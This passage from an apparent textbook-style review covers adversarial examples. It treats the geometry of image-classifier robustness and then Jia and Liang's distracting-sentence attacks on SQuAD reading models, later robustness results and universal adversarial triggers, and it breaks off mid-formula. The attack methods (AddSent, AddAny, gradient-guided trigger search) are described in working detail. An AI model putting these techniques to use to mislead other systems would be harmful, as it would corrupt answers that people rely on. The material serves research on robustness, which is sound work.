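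Starting from noise also affects the result. A million images of pure noise would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the ordinary network's 3,060. Noise images lie at an average squared distance of 256 from their mean, so a change with a squared length of 2 or 3 hardly alters their spread. If the network becomes confident after such a small change, the samples are still nearly the same noise images, and their participation ratio mostly reflects how easily the network's answer changes. The second prediction is then partly built into the procedure. The result for gibberish fits this interpretation.

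A high participation ratio doesn't prove that a set fills the space, either. For example, the set of all images in which any one pixel has a random brightness and the rest are black has a participation ratio close to the number of pixels, because the variation is spread evenly over all of them. But this set has no volume, and its images are far from any normal photograph. Inferring a short distance from a high dimension requires assuming that the sets are like solid ellipsoids.

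The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figure of about 10 dimensions describes only photographs of a class. People also recognise cats in drawings and in photographs covered in faint noise that varies in every pixel, so the set of images they would call a cat must have more dimensions than the set of photographs.

A second method, which estimates dimension by comparing each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gives a smaller gap. In one dimension, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half the samples, but in ten dimensions this is true of only about one in 1,000. This method gives about 24 dimensions for natural images and 150 for the most robust networks, a sixfold difference instead of 25-fold. But it underestimates high dimensions, and the estimates for networks were still rising at a million samples, so the true gap may be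 larger.

Fewer dimensions also don't make a network's categories match people's. The robust networks' sets vary most in directions that overlap only slightly more than chance with those in which natural images vary most. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues compared robust ImageNet networks with people directly in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that each led two robust networks to favour different classes, then had 60 people choose between those two classes.

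The two networks used to make each picture matched people's choices about half the time, partly because the design meant that one of them always had to match. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

### Feature compression

The set of images a network assigns to a class can extend in so many directions if the network ignores changes along most of them. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) calculated how much this can reduce its robustness to adversarial changes in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, later accepted for ICLR 2026. They compared networks with the best possible classifier, which in their examples chooses the class of the nearest known data point.

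In a simple example, each input is two numbers. Class A contains the points (8, 1) and (−2, 1), and class B contains (2, −1) and (−8, −1). A classifier that checks only whether the second number is positive gets all four right, but changing that number by slightly more than 1 changes its answer. The closest points from different classes, (−2, 1) and (2, −1), are 4.47 apart. A classifier that assigns each input the class of the nearest point withstands any change shorter than half that distance, about 2.24.

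The difference grows as inputs contain more numbers. In one theorem, each input is made by adding or subtracting d random patterns, each with a length of about √d, and the sign of the last pattern determines the class. A linear network that responds only to that sign can use only the part of the last pattern that it doesn't share with the others, which typically has a length of about 1. An attacker needs a change of roughly that size, while the best classifier tolerates one proportional to √d. The network's robustness can therefore be as little as 1/√d of the best possible.

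Even the best classifier does worse against a chosen perturbation than against random noise, but here it tolerates far larger chosen perturbations than the network does. This difference is a reply to a possible objection to the linear explanation, that every classifier has the same weakness. Part of the difference comes from the straight boundary, though, since no straight line does better than 1 in the example with four points. For non-linear networks, Gao and colleagues get a similar ratio by assuming that the gradients are random directions, which may not hold for trained networks.

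The experiments support the theory mainly on artificial data. The theory predicted that linear networks trained on inputs of 12 numbers would tolerate 33% of the change the best classifier could, and they tolerated 36% on average. The ImageNet experiment paired each of four photographs of English springer spaniels with the closest photograph of an Afghan hound. The perturbation that made a network classify a spaniel as an Afghan hound was 6 to 8% of half the distance between the two photographs.

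That fraction is small, but it is more than twenty times the 0.26% that 1/√d gives for a 224-by-224 colour picture. Half the distance to another photograph is also a poor measure of how large a change the best classifier could tolerate, because two photographs of dogs differ in background and pose as well as breed. A short version of the work has a more cautious title, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026).

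Neither account explains why training produces such networks. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, point out that if the data occupy only a few dimensions, many directions lead away from them. The boundary can tilt towards any of these directions without lowering test accuracy, as in Tanay and Griffin's account.

### Does high dimension make adversarial examples inevitable?

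Some earlier work suggested that better training might not help. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. An attack that stays on the inner sphere can't change the correct answer, so any misclassification it finds is a real error.

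One network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet there were errors near almost every point on the inner sphere. The attack found them at an average distance of 0.18 from random points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit that applies to any classifier for the spheres. In n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error can't be much more than

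z/√n

where z is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds as rarely as the classifier errs. An error rate of 1% gives z = 2.33 and, in 500 dimensions, a distance of 0.10. To double that distance, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 600,000. The reason is that nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. Even if all the errors are packed around one pole, a region that covers 1% of the surface has to extend almost to the equator, where most of the points are.

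The same paper shows how feature compression can go undetected on a test set. On spheres with 2,000 dimensions, a classifier could ignore 62% of the numbers in each input and still have an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹⁴.

The limit doesn't carry over easily to real images. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1% of MNIST digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so geometry alone doesn't force the network's errors to be that close. Digits vary a lot in a few directions and very little in the rest, unlike points on a sphere, which vary equally in all directions.

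Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, derived limits for images with pixels between 0 and 1. They hold for any class that the classifier assigns to at most half of all possible images. A random image from that class is already misclassified, or has an adversarial example within a Euclidean distance of ε, with a probability of at least

1 − U e^(−2πε²)/(2πε)

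U measures how concentrated the class is. It is the class's highest density divided by the density of images spread evenly over the whole cube. If the class itself is spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and at least 99.97% of its images are vulnerable at ε = 1.

Real classes are very different. The class of all 32-by-32 colour images whose values lie in the darker half of the range is far more varied than any class of photographs, but its U is already 2³⁰⁷². For this class, the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18, ten times what a limit of 8/255 per value allows.

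Shafahi and colleagues recognise that concentration matters more than the number of pixels. They prove that enlarging MNIST digits does not, in principle, make networks easier to fool, which agrees with Tanay and Griffin's experiment on linear classifiers. They also compared CIFAR-10 with MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56, which have about as many pixel values per image as CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 networks were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They suggest that the maximum achievable robustness is lower for varied, complex classes, and call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance.

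### What human vision adds

Human judgement provides the most direct argument against the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable. A limit that applies to every classifier also applies to people, so if people keep giving the right answer when images change slightly, real images must violate the assumptions behind the limit. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) makes this argument against the view that no robust classifier exists, while noting that people make errors too.

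*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) shows that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a small part of image space. Suppose each image is a vector of n numbers, scaled so that its length is at most 1, and some classifier withstands perturbations up to ε on nearly all images. Then at least one class must have nearly all its images in a region whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−nε). For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, the exponential is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Conversely, if each class is concentrated in its own region and the regions are far enough apart, a robust classifier exists.

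The evidence from people also has limits. Human judgement defines the right answer, so altered images that change people's judgement, like some that Bartoldson and colleagues examined, don't count as adversarial examples. Researchers have also mostly tested people on perturbations designed for machines, because nobody can compute the gradient of a human brain. They would consider this a weak black-box test of a network.

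Even so, people easily recognise most of the altered photographs that fool ordinary networks, which is hard to explain if every classifier must fail on images that close to the original. This suggests that more robust classifiers are possible. Pal and colleagues prove that one exists, but only for suitably concentrated data, and their proof generally gives no way to find it.

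## Jia and Liang's distracting sentences for reading comprehension

Text is harder to alter safely than a photograph, because changing a single word can change the right answer. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) avoided this problem by keeping the original text and adding one sentence that looked relevant to the question but didn't answer it.

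### The SQuAD test and its F1 score

Jia and Liang's experiments used the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*; Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which has 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Paid online workers wrote the questions and marked each answer in the paragraph, so a model only has to find the right run of words and copy it. Other workers also marked answers for the development and test questions, so each of these questions has at least three accepted answers.

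Two people can understand a paragraph equally well and still mark slightly different phrases. SQuAD therefore gives partial credit through the F1 score, which compares the words in the model's answer with those in an accepted answer:

precision = shared words / words in the model's answer

recall = shared words / words in the accepted answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the accepted answer is "monsoon trough" and the model answers "movement of the monsoon trough". The scoring ignores punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", so the model's answer counts as four words. Two of them are in the accepted answer, so precision is 2/4. The model's answer includes both accepted words, so recall is 2/2. F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. A stricter measure, exact match, gives this answer 0. If a question has several accepted answers, the model gets its highest F1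 against any of them. Its overall score is the average over all questions, usually multiplied by 100.

By 2017, the best model had an F1 score of 84.7, not far below the human score of 91.2. But models seemed able to do much of the task by matching words. Rajpurkar and colleagues had asked workers to phrase questions in their own words and disabled copying and pasting. Even so, their simple linear model, which compared the words and grammar of the question with those of each sentence, chose the sentence containing the answer 79.3% of the time. Its F1 score was only 51.0, mainly because it often picked the wrong words within the sentence.

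### A sentence that resembles the question

The closest equivalent of a faint perturbation in text would be a paraphrase, which changes the words but keeps the meaning. Jia and Liang decided against paraphrasing because software couldn't do it reliably enough, and most small edits change the meaning. In their example, changing two words turns "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" into "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", which describes a different person and year. Words also can't change gradually, the way a pixel's brightness can.

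Jia and Liang's best-known example uses a paragraph about the quarterback Peyton Manning, which mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The question asks for the name of the quarterback who was 38 in that game, and a model called BiDAF correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added this sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The model changed its answer to "Jeff Dean", although the new sentence concerns a different number and a different game.

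Jia and Liang produced distracting sentences with a method called AddSent. They illustrate its four steps with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. Change the meaning of the question. AddSent replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, taken from a dictionary database. It replaces names and numbers with similar ones, using a table in which words that occur in similar contexts are close together. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If no word can be replaced, AddSent leaves the paragraph as it is.
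2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and picked one fake answer for each, such as "Jeff Dean" for people. For the ABC question, the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. Combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 grammatical rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
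4. Have people correct it. Five workers each edit the sentence separately, and three others remove any version that is ungrammatical or gives a different answer to the original question.

This leaves up to five approved sentences. AddSent tries each one on the model and keeps the one that produces the lowest F1 score. The final score is an average of these worst cases, as robust accuracy is, but each is chosen from at most five sentences.

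### Three other attacks

AddOneSent picks one of the approved sentences at random. It doesn't query the model, so every model gets the same altered paragraphs.

AddAny drops the requirement that the added text make sense. It starts with ten random words from a list of 1,000 common ones and revises them one position at a time. For each position, it tries 20 random common words and every word in the question, and keeps the word that lowers the model's score the most. AddCommon works the same way but uses only the common words.

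These two attacks need the probability the model gives each possible answer in order to compare candidate words. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and an entirely wrong answer 40%, so its expected F1 score is 0.6. If a new word changes the probabilities to 55% and 45%, the model's answer stays the same but its expected score falls to 0.55, which shows that the word helped the attack. Szegedy and colleagues had replaced the label with a smooth loss in 2013 for the same reason.

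Jia and Liang developed the attacks using two network designs, BiDAF and Match-LSTM. They tested each design as a single network and as an ensemble of several networks. The table gives the average F1 scores of these four models on 1,000 randomly chosen questions from the development set.

| Attack | Text added | Access to the model | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | none | – | 75.6 |
| AddOneSent | a random approved sentence | none | 43.4 |
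| AddSent | the most damaging approved sentence | answers to up to five altered paragraphs | 31.3 |
| AddCommon | ten common words | up to thousands of queries, with probabilities | 46.1 |
| AddAny | ten common words or question words | up to thousands of queries, with probabilities | 6.7 |

None of the attacks uses the gradient. AddOneSent needs neither a surrogate model nor the victim model's answers, so it requires less access than any of the black-box image attacks described earlier, yet it lowers the score by more than 30 points.

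### Sixteen models and a group of people

Jia and Liang then ran AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve other published models that they hadn't used while developing the attacks. Across all sixteen models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent and to 46.6 under AddOneSent.

The models' ranking also changed under AddSent. The model with the highest original score, an ensemble called ReasoNet, fell from 81.1 to 39.4. A single network called Mnemonic Reader fell from 78.5 to 46.6, which was the highest score of the sixteen models under AddSent. Jia and Liang didn't test why Mnemonic Reader did better, but they suggest that one of its layers, which links distant parts of a paragraph, may help it gather all the evidence for the right answer.

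People took the same test, with three workers answering each question. Their majority answers scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs, 79.5 under AddSent and 89.2 under AddOneSent.

The 13.1-point drop in the human score under AddSent overstates how easily people were misled. People sometimes make careless mistakes, and AddSent counts only the worst answer across all the versions of a paragraph. Suppose five groups of workers independently answer the same unaltered question, and each group has a 7.4% chance of getting it wrong. The chance that all five are right is 0.926⁵, or 68%, so counting only the worst answer would lower the score to 68 without any attack. The real score of 79.5 is higher, probably because people tend to make mistakes on the same hard questions and because some questions had fewer than five versions. A trained model gives the same answer whenever it reads the same text,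 so random mistakes don't lower its score in this way.

AddOneSent allows a fairer comparison because it uses only one version of each paragraph. People lost 3.4 points, and the sixteen models lost an average of 28.8.

### Which questions fooled the models

To find out what caused the errors, Jia and Liang looked at questions that a model had answered exactly right before the attack and wrong afterwards. In 96.6% of these cases, the model took its answer from the added sentence. People did so in only 27.3% of their errors, which suggests that most human mistakes had nothing to do with the attack.

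Jia and Liang also read 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures to check that the added sentences were fair. Seven had small grammatical errors. Only one could be read as answering the question, because AddSent had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Some sentences fooled the model even though they were very unhelpful. For the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the added text was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption".

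The models coped better with two kinds of question:

| BiDAF ensemble | Questions it still got right | Questions it now got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shares a four-word phrase with the original paragraph | 41.5% | 21.0% |
| Has eight words or fewer | 32.7% | 11.8% |

Both patterns suggest that the models rely on matching words. An original paragraph that contains an exact phrase from the question has an advantage over the added sentence. Question length matters because AddSent always changes at least one word of the question. The added sentence can still share many words with a long question, but it may share almost none with a short question whose main word was changed.

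In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) tested this idea more directly on another SQuAD network. They used gradients to estimate how much each word of a question contributed to the network's original answer. AddSent-style attacks were 50% more likely to succeed when the added sentence contained the nouns that had contributed most.

This explanation fits AddCommon less well. Its text is meaningless and includes words from the question only if they happen to be common ones, yet it lowered the average score by almost 30 points. Some of the models' weakness must come from something other than the added text's resemblance to the question.

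### Transfer between reading models

Jia and Liang also tested whether text chosen to fool one model would fool the others. Each row of the table shows how the added text was chosen, and each column gives one model's F1 score.

| Text chosen to fool | Match-LSTM, single | Match-LSTM, ensemble | BiDAF, single | BiDAF, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
| No particular model (AddOneSent) | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
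| Match-LSTM, single (AddSent) | 27.3 | 33.4 | 40.3 | 39.1 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble (AddSent) | 31.6 | 29.4 | 40.2 | 38.7 |
| BiDAF, single (AddSent) | 32.7 | 34.8 | 34.3 | 37.4 |
| BiDAF, ensemble (AddSent) | 32.7 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 34.2 |
| Match-LSTM, single (AddAny) | 7.6 | 54.1 | 57.1 | 60.9 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble (AddAny) | 44.9 | 11.7 | 50.4 | 54.8 |
| BiDAF, single (AddAny) | 58.4 | 60.5 | 4.8 | 46.4 |
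| BiDAF, ensemble (AddAny) | 48.8 | 51.1 | 25.0 | 2.7 |

AddSent and AddOneSent choose from the same approved sentences, so the AddOneSent row is the best comparison for the AddSent scores. A sentence chosen to fool one model lowered another model's score by 5 to 10 points more than a randomly chosen one did. The same sentences therefore tend to mislead different models, but most of the drop in score occurs whichever approved sentence is added.

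AddAny's word lists were much more specific to the model they were made for, which scored below 12 on them, while the other models mostly scored between 45 and 61. Lists made for an ensemble transferred better to the single network of the same design than lists made for the single network did to the ensemble, especially for BiDAF. This matches the ImageNet results, where images made to fool several networks at once were more likely to fool a new one.

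### What a retrained model learned

Adversarial training had made image networks more robust, so Jia and Liang tried something similar for reading comprehension. Running all of AddSent on the whole training set would have cost too much, because people have to edit every sentence. They instead used only the first three steps to make a raw sentence for each training question, then trained a BiDAF network on the original and altered paragraphs together.

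To see what the network had learned, they also tested it with a modified attack called AddSentMod, which puts the sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end and uses different fake answers. When the correct answer is a person, for example, the fake answer is "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean".

| Test | Original training data | With altered paragraphs added |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.8 | 75.1 |
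| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The retrained network scored almost as well under AddSent as on ordinary passages, but it did nearly as badly under AddSentMod as it had before retraining. Jia and Liang concluded that it had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. It could do both without checking whether a sentence answers the question. Image networks trained only on FGSM examples had a similar problem.

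AddSentMod changes two things at once, so its score doesn't show which change mattered more. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tested the changes separately on a stronger version of BiDAF. They also made more varied training data by placing each added sentence at a random position and drawing its fake answer from all the SQuAD training answers of the right type.

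| Test | Ordinary training | Trained on AddSent | Trained on varied sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.65 | 83.76 | 83.49 |
| Sentence at the end, usual fake answers | 42.45 | 79.55 | 76.95 |
| Sentence at the start, usual fake answers | 41.46 | 51.96 | 77.45 |
| Sentence at the start, new fake answers | 41.96 | 46.85 | 77.06 |

Moving the distracting sentence to the start of the paragraph lowered the AddSent-trained network's score by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by only another 5.1. Most of the network's apparent robustness therefore came from ignoring the end of the paragraph. The network trained on varied sentences couldn't rely on the sentence's position or on familiar fake answers, and its score hardly changed between the three attacks. But all three attacks use similarly constructed sentences, so the result doesn't show that this network would resist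 other kinds of distracting text.

Wang and Bansal also gave the network information about which words in the question had synonyms or opposites in the paragraph. This raised its AddSent score by about two points, whether or not it had trained on varied sentences. A lack of information about opposites, such as "domestic" and "foreign", was therefore not the main problem.

### Overstability and oversensitivity

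Jia and Liang call the reading models overstable because these models fail to react to a change that alters the meaning. The researchers contrast this with the oversensitivity of an image network that changes its answer because of faint noise, which doesn't alter the meaning.

The model is overstable in how it treats the added sentence. A sentence saying that Jeff Dean was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII would be a good reason to answer "Jeff Dean". Changing the age to a jersey number and the game to Champ Bowl XXXIV removes that reason, but the model still answers "Jeff Dean". This can look like oversensitivity because the model's answer to the Super Bowl question changed while the right answer stayed the same. The term "overstability" fits AddAny and AddCommon less well. The text they add has no meaning, so a model that changes its answer because of it is oversensitive, much like an image network.

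Mudrakarta and colleagues found overstability in how models read the questions themselves. They studied a network that answers questions about pictures. It correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, and gave the same answer when asked how spherical they were. The researchers then took the questions the network had answered correctly and replaced the subject of each with an unrelated noun, and 75.6% of the answers stayed the same.

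The same network was also oversensitive. Its accuracy fell from 61.1% to 35.5% when each question began with "in not a lot of words", a phrase that should not change the answer. According to *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021), automatic essay graders have both weaknesses.

Overstability also affects networks that classify images. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that they could change what almost any MNIST or ImageNet picture depicts without changing the values inside the network. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found that training networks to resist small changes can make them more overstable. They turned a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, and networks trained this way still labelled it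 "3".

One of the networks Tramèr and colleagues tested came with a mathematical proof of robustness. The proof showed that for 87% of MNIST test images, the network answered correctly and would keep that answer if no pixel changed by more than 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues altered digits by hand within this limit, and people read 88% of the results as a different digit. The network's answer matched people's on only 12% of the altered images. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed that the network would keep its original answer even when the alteration had made that answer wrong.

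Overstability still occurs in large language models. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) replaced key words in familiar programming problems with their opposites, such as "max" with "min". Only 54% of the programs the models wrote reflected the change.

### Are unnatural sentences a fair test?

A critic could object that AddSent tests models on a kind of text they were never trained to read, so a low score is no surprise. Hardly any Wikipedia paragraph about a television company, for example, ends with a sentence about "the NBC division of Central Park". The objection is partly right, because a SQuAD score only estimates performance on questions from the same source, and the attack doesn't make that estimate wrong.

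But an unfamiliar source alone doesn't explain such a large drop. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, repeated the SQuAD procedure on other kinds of text and tested more than 100 models. They also answered about 1,000 questions from each new set themselves. The table compares their results with Jia and Liang's AddOneSent figures, which come from different models and people.

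| Change from the original test | Points lost by models | Points lost by people |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times articles | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon product reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |
| AddOneSent | 28.8 | 3.4 |

Models also lost many points on natural text from new sources, so artificial sentences aren't their only difficulty. People's scores fell about as much on AddOneSent as on the Amazon reviews, but models' scores fell considerably more on AddOneSent. This suggests that the added sentences exploit a particular weakness in the models, in addition to being unfamiliar.

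Miller and colleagues also ran Jia and Liang's attacks on their models. Models with higher SQuAD scores generally did better under attack too, but the correlation was weaker than for natural text. SQuAD scores accounted for 79% of the variation in AddOneSent scores, compared with 89% or more for each of the new sources.

The weakness may come from the training data rather than the models. Wang and Bansal point out that the answer to most SQuAD questions is in a sentence worded much like the question. A model that picks the most similar sentence is rarely wrong during training, so training does little to teach it anything more demanding. In *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems* (2020), Jia likewise blames such failures on datasets that cover only a narrow range of valid inputs.

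Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, tested whether the training data had simply lacked variety by training models further on a small number of adversarial examples. If it had, a few examples should raise the score under attack without lowering the ordinary score. Training on 400 examples closed more than 60% of the gap between BiDAF's two scores, but its ordinary score fell by about 7%. They suspect that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence, which in an ordinary paragraph may contain the answer, so the result is hard to interpret. Wang and Bansal's experiment is better evidence that the problem lay in the training data, because training on varied sentences raised the AddSent score by 34.5 points and lowered the ordinary score by only 1.2.

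How an attack selects its examples also affects what the score means. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, points out that if a model makes any mistakes, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores zero, however good it is otherwise. This is a reason for caution with AddAny, which uses thousands of queries to search for failures. It applies less to AddSent, which chooses from at most five sentences, and not at all to AddOneSent, which chooses without querying the model. Bowman also objects to papers that cite the 2017 scores as if they described current systems, since by 2019 the best models lost only about half as many points under AddSent.

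## Irrelevant text and later language models

AddSent more than halved the average F1 score of the sixteen models that Jia and Liang tested in 2017. Since then, researchers have varied the training data, written harder questions and built much larger models.

### Where the distracting sentence goes

Wang and Bansal showed that a network trained on varied distracting sentences did far better under attack. They also trained four versions of the network that differed only in where the distracting sentences appeared in the training paragraphs. The table gives F1 scores for distracting sentences at the start and at the end of the paragraph.

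| Position in training | Tested at the end | Tested at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.22 | 79.81 |
| End | 79.54 | 51.96 |
| Middle | 74.74 | 74.33 |
| Random | 76.33 | 77.38 |

The version trained with distracting sentences in the middle of the paragraph also did well when they were at the start or end, although its training data had none there. This is probably because a network can easily learn to ignore the first or last sentence, but the middle of a paragraph is harder to identify, so this version had to learn something about the sentences themselves.

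Wang and Bansal then looked at the remaining errors of their best network, which also had information about synonyms and opposites. About 64% of these errors were on questions the network got wrong even without an added sentence. In another 33%, it took its answer from the distracting sentence, though a few of those sentences were badly made and did answer the question.

*Power in Numbers* (2024) replaced Jia and Liang's paid workers with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which wrote up to five distracting sentences for each question. Adding one of these sentences lowered the F1 score of ELECTRA-Small, a network with 14 million weights, from 83.9 to 29.2. Training with one distracting sentence per paragraph generalised poorly, and the study recommends training with four.

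### Questions with no answer

A model that always copies the most similar phrase will do well on SQuAD, where every question has an answer in the paragraph. SQuAD 2.0, released in 2018, added questions that seem to fit the paragraph but have no answer in it. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2019) reports that these questions make up a third of the training set and half of the test set. The best model it lists had an F1 score of 90.1, just above the human score of 89.5.

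Learning to reject questions can make a model oversensitive, so that it changes its answer when only the wording has changed. In *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019) tested for this by replacing words with synonyms. They also tested for overstability, the failure to notice a difference in meaning, by combining AddSent paragraphs with unanswerable questions. The table gives F1 scores for BERT, a language model that Google trained on a large amount of text and that others then adapted to particular tasks.

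| Examples used to train BERT | Different meaning | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions only | 48.8 | 73.1 |
| Different meaning only | 77.8 | 26.4 |
| Same meaning only | 48.8 | 79.9 |
| Ordinary questions and both kinds | 84.1 | 76.5 |

Training on differences in meaning made BERT much worse at handling synonyms. Zhou and colleagues noticed that most models learned to answer "unanswerable", which would explain much of the fall, so they left unanswerable questions out of the "different meaning" scores. Training on both synonyms and differences in meaning made BERT better at handling each, but lowered its score on ordinary questions from 82.7 to 79.0. Two older networks became slightly worse at handling synonyms even after training on both.

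### Questions written against a model

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked people to write questions while a model tried to answer them, and kept questions that the model got wrong. They did this with three models in turn: BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, a stronger version of BERT.

The model used to select the questions will score badly on them by design, so a more useful test is whether training on them improves other models. After training on questions written against BiDAF, RoBERTa had an F1 score of 39.9 on questions that it couldn't answer after ordinary SQuAD training. Training on questions written against RoBERTa itself raised this only to 41.0, so the questions written against the much weaker BiDAF had exposed many of the same gaps.

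Ordinary edits lower models' scores far less than questions or sentences designed to mislead do. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced SQuAD paragraphs with later versions of the same Wikipedia text. The F1 scores of BERT and similar models fell by at most about 3%.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether edits changed the sentence containing the answer. That sentence was unchanged in 34.5% of the edits that caused an error and 71.5% of those that didn't. Natural edits thus tend to cause errors when they alter the answer sentence, which AddSent does not change.

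### Later models on the 2017 test

The next table gives F1 scores on Jia and Liang's original data. The later figures come from Yang and colleagues. KAR is a network that uses a dictionary database of related words.

| Model | Ordinary questions | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of sixteen models, 2017 | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 |
| KAR, 2018 | 83.5 | 60.1 | 72.3 |
| BERT | 91.4 | 61.0 | 71.1 |
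| BERT with adversarial training | 92.4 | 63.5 | 72.5 |

BERT lost 30.4 points under AddSent, compared with an average loss of 39.0 for the models tested in 2017. KAR scored almost eight points lower than BERT on ordinary questions but slightly higher under AddOneSent, so the more robust model had the lower test score.

The adversarial training in the last row works much as it does for images. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and Yang and colleagues shifted these numbers in the direction that raised the loss. This training improved BERT's score by 1.0 point on ordinary questions and by 2.5 points on AddSent. Making a model resistant to small changes in its embeddings evidently does little to help it reject a whole misleading sentence.

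Few scores have been published for recent models on the original data. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, used the stricter exact-match score. ELECTRA-small's score fell from 78.2% to 54.0%, and that of ELECTRA-base, which has about eight times as many weights, fell from 85.5% to 68.9%. These falls may look smaller than Jia and Liang's partly because of how the results were counted. The test has more than 3,000 items, so it probably counts each altered paragraph separately, while Jia and Liang counted only the worst result for each of 1,000 questions.

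Larger language models also have this problem. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that the Llama 3 models did substantially worse on adversarial question answering, including Jia and Liang's data, than on ordinary SQuAD.

In *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) make a more detailed comparison using AddSentDiverse, Wang and Bansal's varied version of the attack. They compared GPT-3.5, with and without three worked examples in its instructions, to models trained on SQuAD.

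| Model | Ordinary F1 | F1 with distracting sentence | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 87.09 | 32.47 | 54.62 |
| DeBERTa | 93.69 | 46.44 | 47.25 |
| LUKE | 95.15 | 57.46 | 37.69 |
| GPT-3.5, three examples | 89.64 | 68.04 | 21.60 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 66.84 | 55.59 | 11.25 |

With three examples, GPT-3.5 scored lower than LUKE on ordinary questions but over ten points higher on altered ones, possibly because it hadn't adapted to SQuAD, where the answer is usually in a sentence worded like the question. GPT-3.5 without examples (last row) had the smallest drop in score, but this isn't evidence of greater robustness. It scored much lower on ordinary questions, perhaps because it answered in a style that F1 penalises, and its score on altered questions was also lower.

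Distracting text can also be longer and more plausible than a single sentence. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) used questions that require facts from more than one paragraph and added paragraphs that seemed to lead to a different answer. With four of these paragraphs, GPT-4's F1 score fell by 14 points, even though GPT-4 had helped create the test.

### One phrase for many questions

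Jia and Liang needed a new sentence for each question. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for the textual equivalent of a universal image perturbation. Their universal triggers are fixed sequences of words that push a model towards a chosen answer on many different inputs.

For SQuAD, they chose a false answer for each type of question, such as "january 2014" for questions that begin with "when". They put filler words around it and searched for replacements that would make BiDAF choose the false answer. Because words can't change gradually, they used the gradient to estimate the effect of each possible replacement. If e is the embedding of the current word, the method looks for the word whose embedding e′ gives the lowest value of

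(e′ − e)·∇L

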